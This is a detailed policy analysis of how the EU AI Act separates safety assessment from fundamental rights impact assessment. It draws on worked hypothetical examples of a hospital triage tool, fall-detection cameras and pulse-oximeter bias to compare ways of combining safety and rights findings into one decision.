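In December 2025, FRA published a study based on interviews with AI experts and with providers and deployers of AI systems in several EU countries, including Germany and Ireland. In the study, FRA calls for oversight authorities to have enough money, staff and technical support. FRA's director, Sirpa Rautio, said that assessing risks to rights is "good practice and good for business" and gives companies legal certainty.

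The interviews help explain how organisations think about these risks, but they are weak evidence on whether assessments work. They took place about two years before the duty begins to apply, so they could not cover experience with mandatory assessments under Article 27. Interviews also cannot establish whether an organisation that assessed its system harmed fewer people than one that did not.

The Catalan model has had more practical testing. APDCAT reports that the model's working group has applied it to five real cases and that Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country use it as a reference. The earlier cases came from education, human resources, health and social welfare, and included a system at the Spanish bank CaixaBank. The Polytechnic University of Turin, where Mantelero teaches, said these cases showed that organisations could simplify the procedure by avoiding long checklists.

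These cases are good evidence that organisations can carry out the method on real systems. They are weaker evidence that it is reliable, because the group that developed the method also tested it. In an interview with APDCAT, Mantelero said that the result will always depend on the expert's skill and judgement. A simple test would be to have two teams assess the same system and compare the rights they select and the ratings they give. If one team rated equal treatment as low and the other as very high, the four levels would not mean much.

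The Commission's trial of its template could provide better evidence if the AI Office asked participants to record how many hours they spent and what they changed. Volunteers are probably more careful than the average deployer, so they may spend more hours than others would.

### Is it just paperwork?

Companies and public bodies may see the assessment as one more form to fill in. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, supports the duty but warns that the temptation to turn the assessment into a simple checklist is strong and dangerous. An organisation that has ticked every box may become more confident in a harmful system, and can show the completed form to anyone who complains.

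Mantelero responds to the charge of bureaucracy partly by arguing that everyone is better off if technology respects fundamental rights. That is true, but a sceptic could agree that technology should respect rights and still doubt that filling in tables helps.

A more persuasive reply is that the assessment can prevent mistakes that take a lot of time to correct. Suppose the city spends 300 hours on its assessment, and officials need five hours to correct each wrongly suspended payment. The assessment saves as much staff time as it takes if it prevents 60 wrongful suspensions, a tenth of the 600 the city expects in one year. This doesn't count what the families would have lost. For the village with a few dozen claims, 300 hours would be very hard to justify, which is a good reason to vary the depth of the assessment.

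Timing also makes a large difference. If the city assesses the system before it signs the contract, it can still demand data on error rates, change how suspensions work or decide not to buy the system. If it waits until the week before launch, as Article 27 would allow, the staff will mostly describe decisions they can no longer change.

One way to check whether an assessment changed a project is to compare the plans from before and after it. If every safeguard in the final document was already in the project plan, the plan may have been unusually good, but more likely the team wrote down what it was going to do anyway. The city's decision to keep paying people during investigations would be a better sign, because it costs money and nobody had proposed it until the team rated the right to social assistance.

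## Where EU law separates safety assessment from rights assessment

By the time the city assesses its housing benefit system, the company that sold it should already have examined its risks. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of most high-risk systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights together. Safety and rights assessment separate after that, because only some deployers have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), depending on who they are and which list classifies the system as high-risk.

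### The provider's share

Article 9 describes a process that continues for the whole life of the system. In the current wording, which a law firm reproduces in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider:

1. identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended
2. estimates and evaluates the risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse
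3. evaluates any other risks that appear in data collected after the sale
4. reduces the risks through better design where possible, then through controls, and then through information and training for deployers

The provider must also test the system against thresholds it set beforehand and judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Nearly all of this is also in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The main addition is that the harm can be unequal treatment or a loss of privacy as well as an injury.

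Article 9(3) limits the risk management process to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. The firm that sells the city its fraud software can retrain the model so that it wrongly flags fewer people born abroad, but the firm can't decide whether the city suspends a family's rent money before anyone has investigated. The limit is reasonable, since a provider shouldn't have to answer for its customers' policies, but someone else then has to assess those policies.

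Deployers have duties under Article 26 whether or not they must carry out a FRIA. They must follow the system's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Employers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. None of these duties requires deployers to study how their own policies affect people's rights.

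### Which systems need no FRIA

The 2026 amendment removed the statement that a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) "shall complement" a data protection impact assessment, and deployers may now refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them into the FRIA. But it did not change who must carry out a FRIA. The duty still does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is in a regulated product, AI in critical infrastructure, most uses by private companies, or listed systems that their providers have validly exempted from the high-risk tier.

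The high-risk rules also exempt systems already on the market before the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Union explains in the amendment that this exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. An insurer that starts using a pricing model in 2029 would therefore seem not to need a FRIA if the provider first sold that model in 2027 and has not significantly changed it. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

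The FRIA exemption for critical infrastructure is based on the assumption that the harm is mainly physical. But a grid operator might use AI to choose which districts lose power when the network is close to failing. The system could work perfectly and still cut off the same poor district every time because it has no hospital or large factory. Safety engineers would count this as a success, and no one would have to do a FRIA.

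The table compares four systems under the amended Act.

| | Stroke scan software | AI safety component in a factory press | Hiring tool | Emergency triage tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why it is high-risk | Medical device | Machinery | Listed use | Listed use, and often a medical device too |
| Does the provider have to manage risks to rights? | Yes | Only as far as machinery law will require it | Yes | Yes |
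| Who checks it before sale? | A notified body | Depends on machinery law | The provider | A notified body if device law requires one, otherwise the provider |
| Does the deployer owe a FRIA? | No | No | Only if it is a public body or provides public services | Only if it is a public body or provides public services |
| When do the duties start? | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028, through machinery law | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 as a listed use |

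A public hospital that buys both the stroke software and the triage tool must therefore assess how the triage tool affects patients' rights, but not how the stroke software does. This distinction is partly reasonable, because the triage tool sets the order in which doctors see patients, while the stroke software mainly has to read scans correctly. But the stroke software could do at least as much harm as an unfair triage tool if it misses more strokes in one ethnic group than in others.

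The hospital will probably need a data protection impact assessment for both, since they process health data on a large scale. The assessment would fill part of the gap, though Mantelero's objection that such assessments neglect rights other than data protection also applies.

The hospital could also test both systems for bias itself. The amendment allows deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it does not require them to check for bias. Providers must examine their data for bias, so for the stroke software that legal duty falls on the provider, which has no data on this hospital's patients.

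The start date for the triage tool is less clear than it appears in the table. If the tool is also a medical device, it is high-risk by both routes, and the amendment does not settle which of the two dates applies, so a cautious hospital would plan for the earlier one.

### Sections A and B of Annex I

The stroke software and the factory press are both high-risk because of product law, but they fall under different sections of Annex I. Section A now lists 11 laws on products such as toys, lifts, protective equipment and medical devices. The AI Act applies directly to high-risk AI in these products, alongside the product law. Section B covers vehicles, trains, marine equipment, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery. For AI that is high-risk because of a Section B product, almost nothing in the Act applies directly except the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing, and a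 group of final articles that mostly amend other laws.

Moving a product from Section A to Section B therefore removes the direct force of:

- the provider's duties on risk management, data, documentation, logs and human oversight
- the deployer's duties under Article 26, including the duty to tell workers
- the power of equality bodies and other rights authorities to obtain documents under the Act

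Lawmakers must put any AI Act requirements they want to keep into product law. For machinery, the Commission must add requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, human oversight, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The added requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a consistent level of protection. For aviation, the Commission only has to take the AI Act's technical requirements into account when it writes the relevant rules.

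Even the stronger version for machinery leaves out some duties. Suppose the factory press uses a camera to stop when a hand gets too close. The camera also films the worker all day. Under Section A, the employer would have had to tell workers about the system before using it, but that duty comes from Article 26, which the Commission does not have to carry over.

It is also uncertain how much of the provider's work on rights will still be required. The Commission must put the new rules into a list of "health and safety requirements". It could read that phrase narrowly and leave out privacy and equal treatment, although the requirement for consistent protection is a good argument against doing so.

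The change will come gradually. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) expects it to affect how authorities assess AI-enabled machinery rather than impose immediate new obligations on all machinery. There are no harmonised machinery standards for AI yet, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, and manufacturers may rely on the standards for the AI Act until there are.

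### What the 2026 amendment settled

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. It delayed those duties by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for regulated products. The European Union said this was mainly because technical standards and national authorities were late.

The amendment left medical devices in Section A but created a way to reduce duplicate duties. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where a product law in Section A already gives protection equivalent to a particular requirement of the AI Act. The Commission may then limit that requirement, provided overall protection does not fall. These limits can apply to providers' technical and organisational duties, but not to deployers' duties under Articles 26 and 27. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must also publish guidelines on avoiding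 duplication.

Manufacturers could already avoid some of the duplication. They can combine their AI risk management with the process that device law requires, keep one set of technical documentation, and sign one declaration of conformity for both laws. "Double duties" is therefore slightly misleading, since much of the work can go into the same files.

### The dispute over medical devices

Device makers wanted more than this. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the revision of device law known as COM(2025) 1023, would also move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. According to Gleiss Lutz, the Commission would then have to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when adopting further device rules. That is closer to the weaker arrangement for aviation than to the one for machinery.

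The trade associations MedTech Europe and BVMed argue that device review already covers the risks and that a second set of duties delays useful products. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* also warns of regulatory complexity and delayed market access.

Health Action International, a campaign group, argues that moving devices out would weaken safeguards. *Medizinprodukte*, from the association of German testing bodies (TÜV-Verband), warns that the member states' position on the device revision would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Fewer independent checks could also take some devices out of the AI Act's high-risk tier. Both sides have money at stake, since manufacturers pay for these checks and testing bodies earn fees from them.

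On 26 March 2026, the European Parliament backed moving devices to Section B by a large majority, Medical Device Network reported. One observer quoted in the report expected a "disorderly transition" if the change went ahead. Parliament changed its position on 7 May, when it agreed with the member states to leave devices where they were during negotiations on the AI Act amendment.

Lawyers disagreed about whether this ended the matter. Gleiss Lutz concluded that the move would not happen. Taylor Wessing, in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, expected the revision of device law to become the main forum for resolving the overlap. The second view seems the safer description of the procedure, because lawmakers are still working on the Commission's proposal and could reopen the question.

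Parliament's health committee has since approved its version, which largely keeps the Commission's text with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Parliament and the member states must still agree on a final text, and medical devices stay in Section A unless that text moves them.

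### Does device law already cover the rights duties?

The industry's argument depends on whether a device that passes its medical review has also met the AI Act's requirements on rights. This table compares the main duties.

| Duty under the AI Act | Position under device law alone |
| --- | --- |
| Manage risks to health and safety | Covered in detail |
| Manage risks to other fundamental rights | No equivalent general duty |
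| Examine data for bias that could harm health | Largely covered, because the manufacturer must show that the device works for its intended patients |
| Examine data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination | No equivalent duty |
| Design the system so that people can oversee it | Partly covered by rules on use errors and instructions |
| Report serious incidents | Covers deaths and serious damage to health, but not breaches of rights law |
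| Tell workers before using the system at work | No equivalent duty |
| Give equality bodies and other rights authorities access to documents | No equivalent power |

The industry is mostly right about safety, where the AI Act adds little to a mature system, but mostly wrong about rights. For example, the emergency triage tool could pass a device review because it makes both men and women safer, even if it misses heart attacks more often in women. The AI Act also requires the manufacturer to examine whether the tool's data are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination.

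Discrimination and data protection law would still apply to hospitals and manufacturers after the move, but those laws often depend on someone complaining. A woman whose heart attack the tool missed would have no way of knowing about the gap. The provider can find the gap before the first sale, which is a strong reason to keep the duty with the provider.

Delays in certification could also harm patients. If a stroke program would spare 200 people a year a serious disability, a six-month wait for a certificate would leave about 100 people with a disability it would have prevented. A queue is quite possible because notified bodies that already review devices have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, only about six months before the duties for devices start. Nobody can yet measure the delay because no manufacturer has had to go through the combined procedure.

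Under Article 73 of the AI Act, device manufacturers report only breaches of rights law as serious incidents, since they already report injuries under device law. The Commission could use its new power to split Article 9 in the same way, limiting the safety part for devices while keeping the part on rights. This seems better than moving devices to Section B, because it would remove most of the repeated work and keep the duties that device law lacks.

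The Commission would have to be careful with the wording of that power, which refers to equivalent protection of "health, safety or fundamental rights". Someone could read the "or" to mean that good protection of health is enough to set aside a duty on rights. The separate condition that overall protection must not fall should rule out that reading.

Moving devices to Section B could also affect the triage tool. The tool is on the list of high-risk uses, so public hospitals must do a FRIA for it. But the exclusion for Section B covers AI that is high-risk because of a product, and the Act does not make clear whether the exclusion also covers a system that is high-risk for both reasons. If it does, hospitals would no longer have to do a FRIA for one of the few medical systems that now require one.

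### The draft standard on risk management

Keeping the duty on rights in the Act will achieve little if providers don't know how to fulfil it. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard, prEN 18228, to show them how. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised standard, providers that follow it can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers.

CEN and CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the same process for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It follows established principles of product safety, with steps much like those of ISO 14971. It requires objective criteria for which risks are acceptable but does not specify acceptable levels.

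Letting providers decide how much risk is acceptable is normal in product safety but more troubling for rights. Suppose one provider of a hiring tool allows it to recommend equally qualified women up to five percentage points less often than men, and another sets the limit at one point. Both have an objective criterion, and because providers check their own hiring tools, no outside body would have to approve either limit before sale. A court might later find that even a one-point gap is unlawful discrimination, in which case neither provider should have treated its gap as an acceptable residual risk.

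The draft addresses this problem in an annex, which covers how the protection of fundamental rights varies and how to set criteria for acceptable interferences with them. But the annex takes up about five of the document's roughly 70 pages and is "informative", meaning that it gives guidance, not requirements. A provider could therefore follow every binding clause without using the guidance on rights. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the committee finished a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope before the public comment stage.

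National standards bodies then collected comments. The Finnish round ran from 10 May to 9 July 2026, according to SFS's *prEN 18228* (2026), and the German one from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The document is still a draft, so following it does not yet give providers a legal presumption.

CEN and CENELEC could now finish the standard quickly, because they decided to skip the final vote on AI standards when the comment stage ends with a positive result (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Comments from that stage would then have to wait for the next version. There is a good case for the shortcut, since providers need a standard before December 2027, but an objection to the rights annex being optional might change nothing until after the first hiring tools have gone through the process.

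## How safety and rights findings are combined into one decision

An organisation can study safety and rights in separate documents, but it must make one decision about whether to sell or use the system. The decision is hardest when the findings conflict, such as when a tool that ranks emergency patients saves lives but misses more emergencies in one group than in another. The organisation then needs a way to compare the findings, a rule for choosing the risk tier, and a standard for how much harm may remain.

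### One error, two kinds of harm

A single fault can cause both a safety harm and a rights harm. A pulse oximeter, for example, estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. It tends to read too high in people with dark skin, so staff may not notice that a patient is dangerously short of oxygen. This can injure the patient, and it is also unequal treatment because it happens more often to some ethnic groups.

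Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples to find patients with hidden, or occult, hypoxemia, meaning that the oximeter showed an oxygen saturation of 92% to 96% when the true figure was below 88%. It was almost three times as common among Black patients as among White patients in both groups they studied, according to a later study, *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*. The later study, which covered 87,971 patients in five databases, also found that oximeter accuracy differed between ethnic groups and linked hidden hypoxemia to death and organ dysfunction.

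Most of this research comes from intensive care, but *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found the same pattern on general wards in US veterans' hospitals. A normal reading was less reassuring for a Black patient than for a White one, even if an earlier reading had closely matched a blood sample.

Averages can hide a higher risk in one group and large errors in individual readings. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes a study by Henry and colleagues of 26,603 intensive care patients, in which 3.6% of White patients and 6.2% of Black patients had hidden hypoxemia. The overall rate works out at 3.8%, close to the rate for White patients, because they made up 92% of the total. In another study in the review, by Burnett and colleagues, oximeters read 0.2 percentage points too low on average for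 White patients and 0.6 points too high for Black patients. Both average errors are under one point, but readings also varied more for Black patients, and people come to harm from the readings that are far off.

The unequal error is well established, but its effect on patients is less certain. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found too few comparable studies to draw firm conclusions about differences in clinical outcomes. Patients with hidden hypoxemia do worse, but some of them may have been sicker to begin with.

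Pulse oximeters are ordinary sensors, but an AI tool that uses their readings can inherit the error, and its developers may not notice it if they test the tool only on the average patient.

### Separate assessments that refer to each other

The EU mostly keeps assessments separate. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), conformity assessments, data protection impact assessments and fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) apply alongside each other and may share material to avoid repetition. ForHumanity, a charity that writes certification schemes for AI, has a similar arrangement. In its *Proportionality Study* (2025), an ethics committee carries out the FRIA, and the organisation may publish its data protection assessment as an addendum.

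Assessing safety and rights separately lets specialists do the work they know and gives each regulator a document about the issues it reviews. For example, a notified body can check a stroke program's clinical tests without reading about the hospital's complaints procedure.

When separate teams assess safety and rights, one team's sensible decision can prevent the other from doing its work. Suppose a hospital's data protection officer advises it to stop recording patients' ethnicity because the triage tool doesn't need this to rank them. If the hospital agrees, the safety team can no longer calculate how often the tool misses emergencies in each ethnic group. The hospital would know less about its patients' safety than before, even if both teams completed their assessments properly.

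Cross-references also go out of date. If the safety team changes the tool's alert threshold in May, a FRIA from March still describes the old error rates. A hospital can reduce this problem by putting the same version number on every assessment and requiring all the teams to approve any change that affects more than one of them. When the teams disagree, someone still has to choose between options, and the separate documents don't specify who.

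### One assessment with several kinds of harm

ISO/IEC 42005, the 2025 standard on AI impact assessment, puts the different harms in one document. It is for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. It includes a taxonomy of harms and benefits, a template of about seven pages and an annex on aligning the assessment with others the organisation has to do. It also covers how to set thresholds for "sensitive" and "restricted" uses. The *Global AI Governance Overview* notes that organisations cannot be certified against the standard, so they cannot use a certificate to show that an assessment was done well.

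With a single assessment, the team describes the system once and can see how its effects are connected. For example, the team could record a missed emergency as an injury and note in the same entry that the tool misses more emergencies in patients with dark skin.

Few teams know enough about every kind of harm. An engineer who has spent 20 years checking infusion pumps may be excellent at finding a dangerous alarm setting but have little idea when a pattern of errors becomes unlawful discrimination. The draft European standard on AI risk management covers health, safety and fundamental rights in one process. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that no other standard under the EU's common framework for product rules has to include fundamental rights in this way, and that this is a new challenge for the bodies that assess products.

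A shared form can also encourage people to subtract harms from benefits, even when they fall on different people. If a table lists "prevents 42 serious injuries a year" next to "less accurate for patients with dark skin", a manager could reasonably conclude that the result is positive overall. The form should therefore record benefits and harms separately for each group, even though this makes it longer.

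### One argument for safety and ethics

Safety engineers often combine their findings in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. They start with a claim, such as that an oil platform is safe to operate, and break it into smaller claims until they have evidence for each one. After the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, a public inquiry led the UK to adopt safety cases for its offshore industry.

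Researchers at the University of York have extended this method to ethics. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, provide a template for arguing that the use of an AI system is ethically acceptable. By this they mean that none of the people affected could reasonably reject the decision to use it. A team that follows the template:

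1. lists the benefits for each affected group
2. lists the residual risks for each group, including injury, psychological harm, loss of privacy and discrimination
3. lists the limits on people's autonomy, such as manipulation or having no way to stop the system
4. judges whether the distribution of all three is fair

The judgement about fairness takes priority and has three steps. The team first looks for groups in an unacceptable position. No group may bear only risks, and a group that bears risks for very little benefit must receive compensation. The team then checks that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. Finally, specialists and affected people, or their representatives, discuss the remaining issues and adjust the plan until everyone can accept it without an unpalatable compromise.

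Porter and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical robo-taxi service. The taxis could hit pedestrians and film them, so pedestrians must get something in return, such as cleaner air. Human taxi drivers who lose their work should get retraining or other compensation. The service would also entrench an inequality if disabled people could not use the cars.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "balanced, integrated and grounded" argument for the safety of a whole AI system. "Balanced" here means that the argument considers safety together with other ethical issues such as privacy and equity.

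A structured argument is the best of these designs for making trade-offs visible, because people can challenge a particular claim or ask for its evidence. But it does not supply its own evidence or remove the hardest judgements. Porter and colleagues leave open how much residual risk of discrimination, lost privacy or psychological harm is tolerable. Agreement may also be impossible. For example, taxi drivers might refuse every offer of compensation, and someone would have to decide whether their refusal was reasonable.

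People who write assurance cases usually want the system approved, which is another reason for caution. A hospital could ask someone outside the project to write the best case against approval.

For most organisations, combining the designs is probably more practical than choosing one. Specialists can keep their separate assessments, which the law often requires, and the organisation can add a short argument comparing the options and their effects on each group. The person who approves the system should read that argument first.

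### Rules for the overall tier

An organisation that has rated several harms still needs a tier for the whole system. It could add or average the ratings, take the worst one, or set a minimum tier for each kind of harm.

Suppose a hospital is considering two systems. One uses cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms to detect falls, and staff can replay the footage. The other assigns beds. Assessors rate five possible harms from 1 (low) to 4 (very high). These ratings are invented.

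| Harm | Fall-detection cameras | Bed assignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injury from wrong output | 1 | 2 |
| Injury from a breakdown | 1 | 2 |
| Injury from misuse | 1 | 2 |
| Delayed treatment | 1 | 2 |
| Loss of privacy | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **10** |
| **Average** | **1.6** | **2.0** |
| **Worst rating** | **4** | **2** |

The system that films patients in the bathroom is rated less risky than the one that assigns beds if the ratings are added or averaged, because its four good safety ratings offset the loss of privacy.

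Giving safety and rights equal weight doesn't reliably solve this. If the assessors average the safety ratings first and then average the result with the privacy rating, the cameras score (1 + 4) ÷ 2 = 2.5 and the bed system still scores 2. But suppose they also rate two other rights that neither system much affects, at 1 each, and average the three rights ratings before combining them with safety. The cameras then score 1.5 and the bed system about 1.7, so the cameras look less risky again.

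Taking the worst rating avoids this problem. Aviation regulators use such a rule when they base a system's requirements on its worst failure. The EU's AI Act has a similar effect, since a system that is high-risk by one route stays high-risk even if harmless in every other respect.

However, the worst-rating rule is sensitive to mistakes. If assessors rate ten minor harms, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrongly rated very high, the system has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of being put in the top tier by mistake. The rule also ignores how harms add up, so a system with five high ratings gets a lower tier than a system with one very high rating and four low ones.

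With minimum tiers, or floors, an organisation decides in advance which findings require at least a certain tier. Here is one possible version:

| Finding | Lowest possible tier | Evidence required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system could contribute to death or irreversible injury | 3 | Tests for each affected group and an independent safety review |
| It could cause a serious loss of a right that is hard to reverse | 3 | A study of less harmful alternatives, consultation and an independent rights review |
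| It could cause a treatable injury or a correctable loss of a right | 2 | Tests of the relevant error and a way to complain |
| None of these | 1 | A short written screening |

The highest floor that applies sets the minimum tier. Assessors can raise the tier if many moderate harms add up, but good results elsewhere cannot lower it. The fall-detection cameras would be in tier 3 because of privacy, so the hospital would need to study alternatives and consult patients. It would not need the extensive safety tests that the table requires for a system that could kill someone.

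Floors often produce the same tier as the worst-rating rule. Their main advantage is that the evidence matches the harm, which matters when a single class covers both safety and rights harms, as the US federal government's "high-impact" category does. Floors also require less comparison between unlike harms. The hospital has to decide which injuries and which losses of rights are grave enough for tier 3, but not how many broken arms equal one unlawful recording. An organisation using ISO/IEC 42005 could include its floors in the thresholds it sets for sensitive uses.

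The difficulty is deciding where to set the floors. As with any severity-first rule, they should apply only to reasonably foreseeable harms. Otherwise, even the bed system would be in tier 3. The organisation should set the floors before it knows which systems it wants to buy.

### When is residual risk "acceptable"?

Tiers determine how much an organisation must do, but some risk will remain afterwards. Under Article 9(5) of the AI Act, the residual risk after the provider's measures must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, also requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible". The article does not state what makes a risk acceptable, or whether a provider may take a system's benefits into account.

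*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) examined this question while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. The Commission had proposed that providers reduce risks "as far as possible". It took most of the wording for this requirement from medical device law but left out the condition that reducing a risk must not worsen the balance of benefit and risk.

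In 2010, the Commission objected to letting device manufacturers weigh the cost of reducing risks. The industry group for notified bodies then reported that nobody knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risks and sell its product. Some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that such a strict rule encourages manufacturers to hide these calculations, since they all have to stop reducing risks at some point.

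They recommend a standard of reasonableness, as in negligence law, where a court considers the likelihood of harm, its severity, the cost of precautions and their effect on the usefulness of the activity. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths, but it would make cars nearly useless. The standard also means that a provider should not sell a product if its risk is still too high for its benefit after every feasible precaution.

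They also suggest an older safety standard, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, an organisation must take a precaution unless the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose a safeguard costs €500,000 and prevents harm valued at €100,000. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, the organisation must adopt the safeguard, and could refuse only if it cost more than €1 million. Some practitioners use a higher multiple for greater risks.

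The final Act is a compromise between the drafts. Lawmakers replaced "as far as possible" with Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible" and limited Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce. But they did not adopt Parliament's wording that risks be "reasonably judged" acceptable, or its reference to involving experts and outside stakeholders.

A provider can still argue that its measures should be proportionate, because the Act calls for "appropriate and targeted" measures and an "appropriate balance" in implementing them. It would be much harder to argue that a cheap, feasible safeguard was unnecessary because few people would benefit. Something close to ALARP (reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable") seems the most workable reading, though no court has confirmed it.

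In practice, the provider usually decides whether the risks are acceptable, and it has a financial interest in the answer. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's decision to "recalibrate" how much AI risk it would accept so that it could keep up with OpenAI. They doubt that standards bodies, made up mostly of industry insiders, have the legitimacy to decide on risks to rights, and they want regulators and affected groups to take part. The draft European standard lets providers set the acceptable level of risk, so the conflict of interest remains.

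### What rights law asks instead

Safety engineers usually accept that useful activities carry some risk. Rights law requires a justification for any interference with a right, even a minor one. European courts ask whether the interference serves a legitimate aim and is suitable, necessary and proportionate.

The fall-detection cameras would probably count as suitable, since they help staff reach patients who have fallen, but they might still be unnecessary. If a floor pressure sensor detects falls equally well and records no images, the hospital should use the sensor, even if the camera footage has never leaked. If no alternative worked as well, a court could still find constant filming in bathrooms disproportionate for patients who rarely fall.

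| | Safety practice | Rights law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Useful activities may carry some risk | An interference needs a justification |
| When to stop looking for improvements | When the next measure is not feasible or costs far too much | When no less harmful measure would achieve the aim |
| Benefits to other people | Can outweigh a risk | Can count, but not against the core of a right |
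| Absolute limits | Risks that no benefit makes tolerable | Prohibited treatment, such as torture, and the core of each right |

The two approaches agree more often than their vocabulary suggests. Both require an organisation to look for a better option before it accepts a harm, and many conflicts are resolved at this step because a better option exists.

Methods for combining safety and rights findings differ most over whether one person's benefit can compensate for another's loss. Gasiola and colleagues argue that if an AI system interferes with the recognised core of a fundamental right, the harm always outweighs the system's purpose. For example, a ministry could not justify secret, permanent surveillance of everyone's conversations by showing that it prevented road accidents. Outside the core, courts do weigh public benefits, so whether an interference is justified is usually open to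 argument.

### The emergency triage tool in numbers

Suppose 100,000 patients a year come to a hospital's emergency department, 80,000 with lighter skin and 20,000 with darker skin. In each group, 5% have an emergency that needs a doctor at once. The triage tool, which relies partly on pulse oximeters, misses 3% of emergencies in patients with lighter skin and 9% in patients with darker skin. Nurses without the tool miss 8% and 10%, respectively. One in five missed emergencies leads to death or serious lasting harm. These figures are invented.

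| | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergencies | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Missed by nurses alone | 320 | 100 | 420 |
| Missed with the tool | 120 | 90 | 210 |
| Serious harms with nurses alone | 64 | 20 | 84 |
| Serious harms with the tool | 24 | 18 | 42 |

The safety team would rate a missed emergency at the highest severity, because patients can die. It would also find that the tool halves the number of serious harms and makes both groups safer. If the team compared the tool only with nurses, it could well judge the residual risk acceptable.

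The rights team would look at who benefits. Of the 42 people the tool saves from serious harm each year, 40 have lighter skin and two have darker skin. Nurses were 1.25 times as likely to miss an emergency in patients with darker skin as in other patients. With the tool, a missed emergency is three times as likely in patients with darker skin. The harm may be irreversible, and patients cannot discover the gap themselves. The team would therefore rate the effect on equal treatment as very high.

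Now suppose the tool gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff at 60 or above. The hospital considers lowering the threshold to 50. The tool would then miss 2% of emergencies in patients with lighter skin and 5% in patients with darker skin, but false alerts would double from 10,000 to 20,000 a year. Doctors would see the falsely flagged patients first while others, including some with real emergencies, wait.

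If one person suffers serious harm for every 500 extra false alerts, the longer waits seriously harm 20 people a year. If those harms are divided in proportion to each group's number of emergencies, 16 fall on people with lighter skin and four on people with darker skin. Patients with lighter skin would therefore have 16 serious harms from missed emergencies and 16 from waiting, while patients with darker skin would have ten from missed emergencies and four from waiting.

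The hospital has two further options. It could lower the threshold only for patients with darker skin, which would add 2,000 false alerts. Or it could keep the threshold at 60 and take a blood sample from anyone with a borderline oximeter reading, whatever their skin colour. Suppose this requires 4,000 blood tests a year and reduces missed emergencies to 2.5% and 4%.

| Option | Serious harms, lighter skin | Serious harms, darker skin | Total | Per 1,000 emergencies, lighter skin | Per 1,000 emergencies, darker skin |
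| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurses alone | 64 | 20 | 84 | 16 | 20 |
| Tool, threshold 60 | 24 | 18 | 42 | 6 | 18 |
| Tool, threshold 50 for everyone | 32 | 14 | 46 | 8 | 14 |
| Tool, threshold 50 for darker skin only | 27 | 11 | 38 | 7 | 11 |
| Tool, threshold 60, with blood tests | 20 | 8 | 28 | 5 | 8 |

If the threshold is lowered for everyone, patients with darker skin suffer four fewer serious harms but patients with lighter skin suffer eight more, so the total rises from 42 to 46. A safety team that looked only at missed emergencies would have called this an improvement, because those fall from 210 to 130.

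A separate threshold for patients with darker skin does better on both the total and the gap. But staff would have to record skin colour and treat patients differently because of it, which needs its own legal justification. The hospital could argue that the oximeter already reads differently for these patients and that the lower threshold partly corrects this. That argument is reasonable, but the hospital should put it to a lawyer before using the tool.

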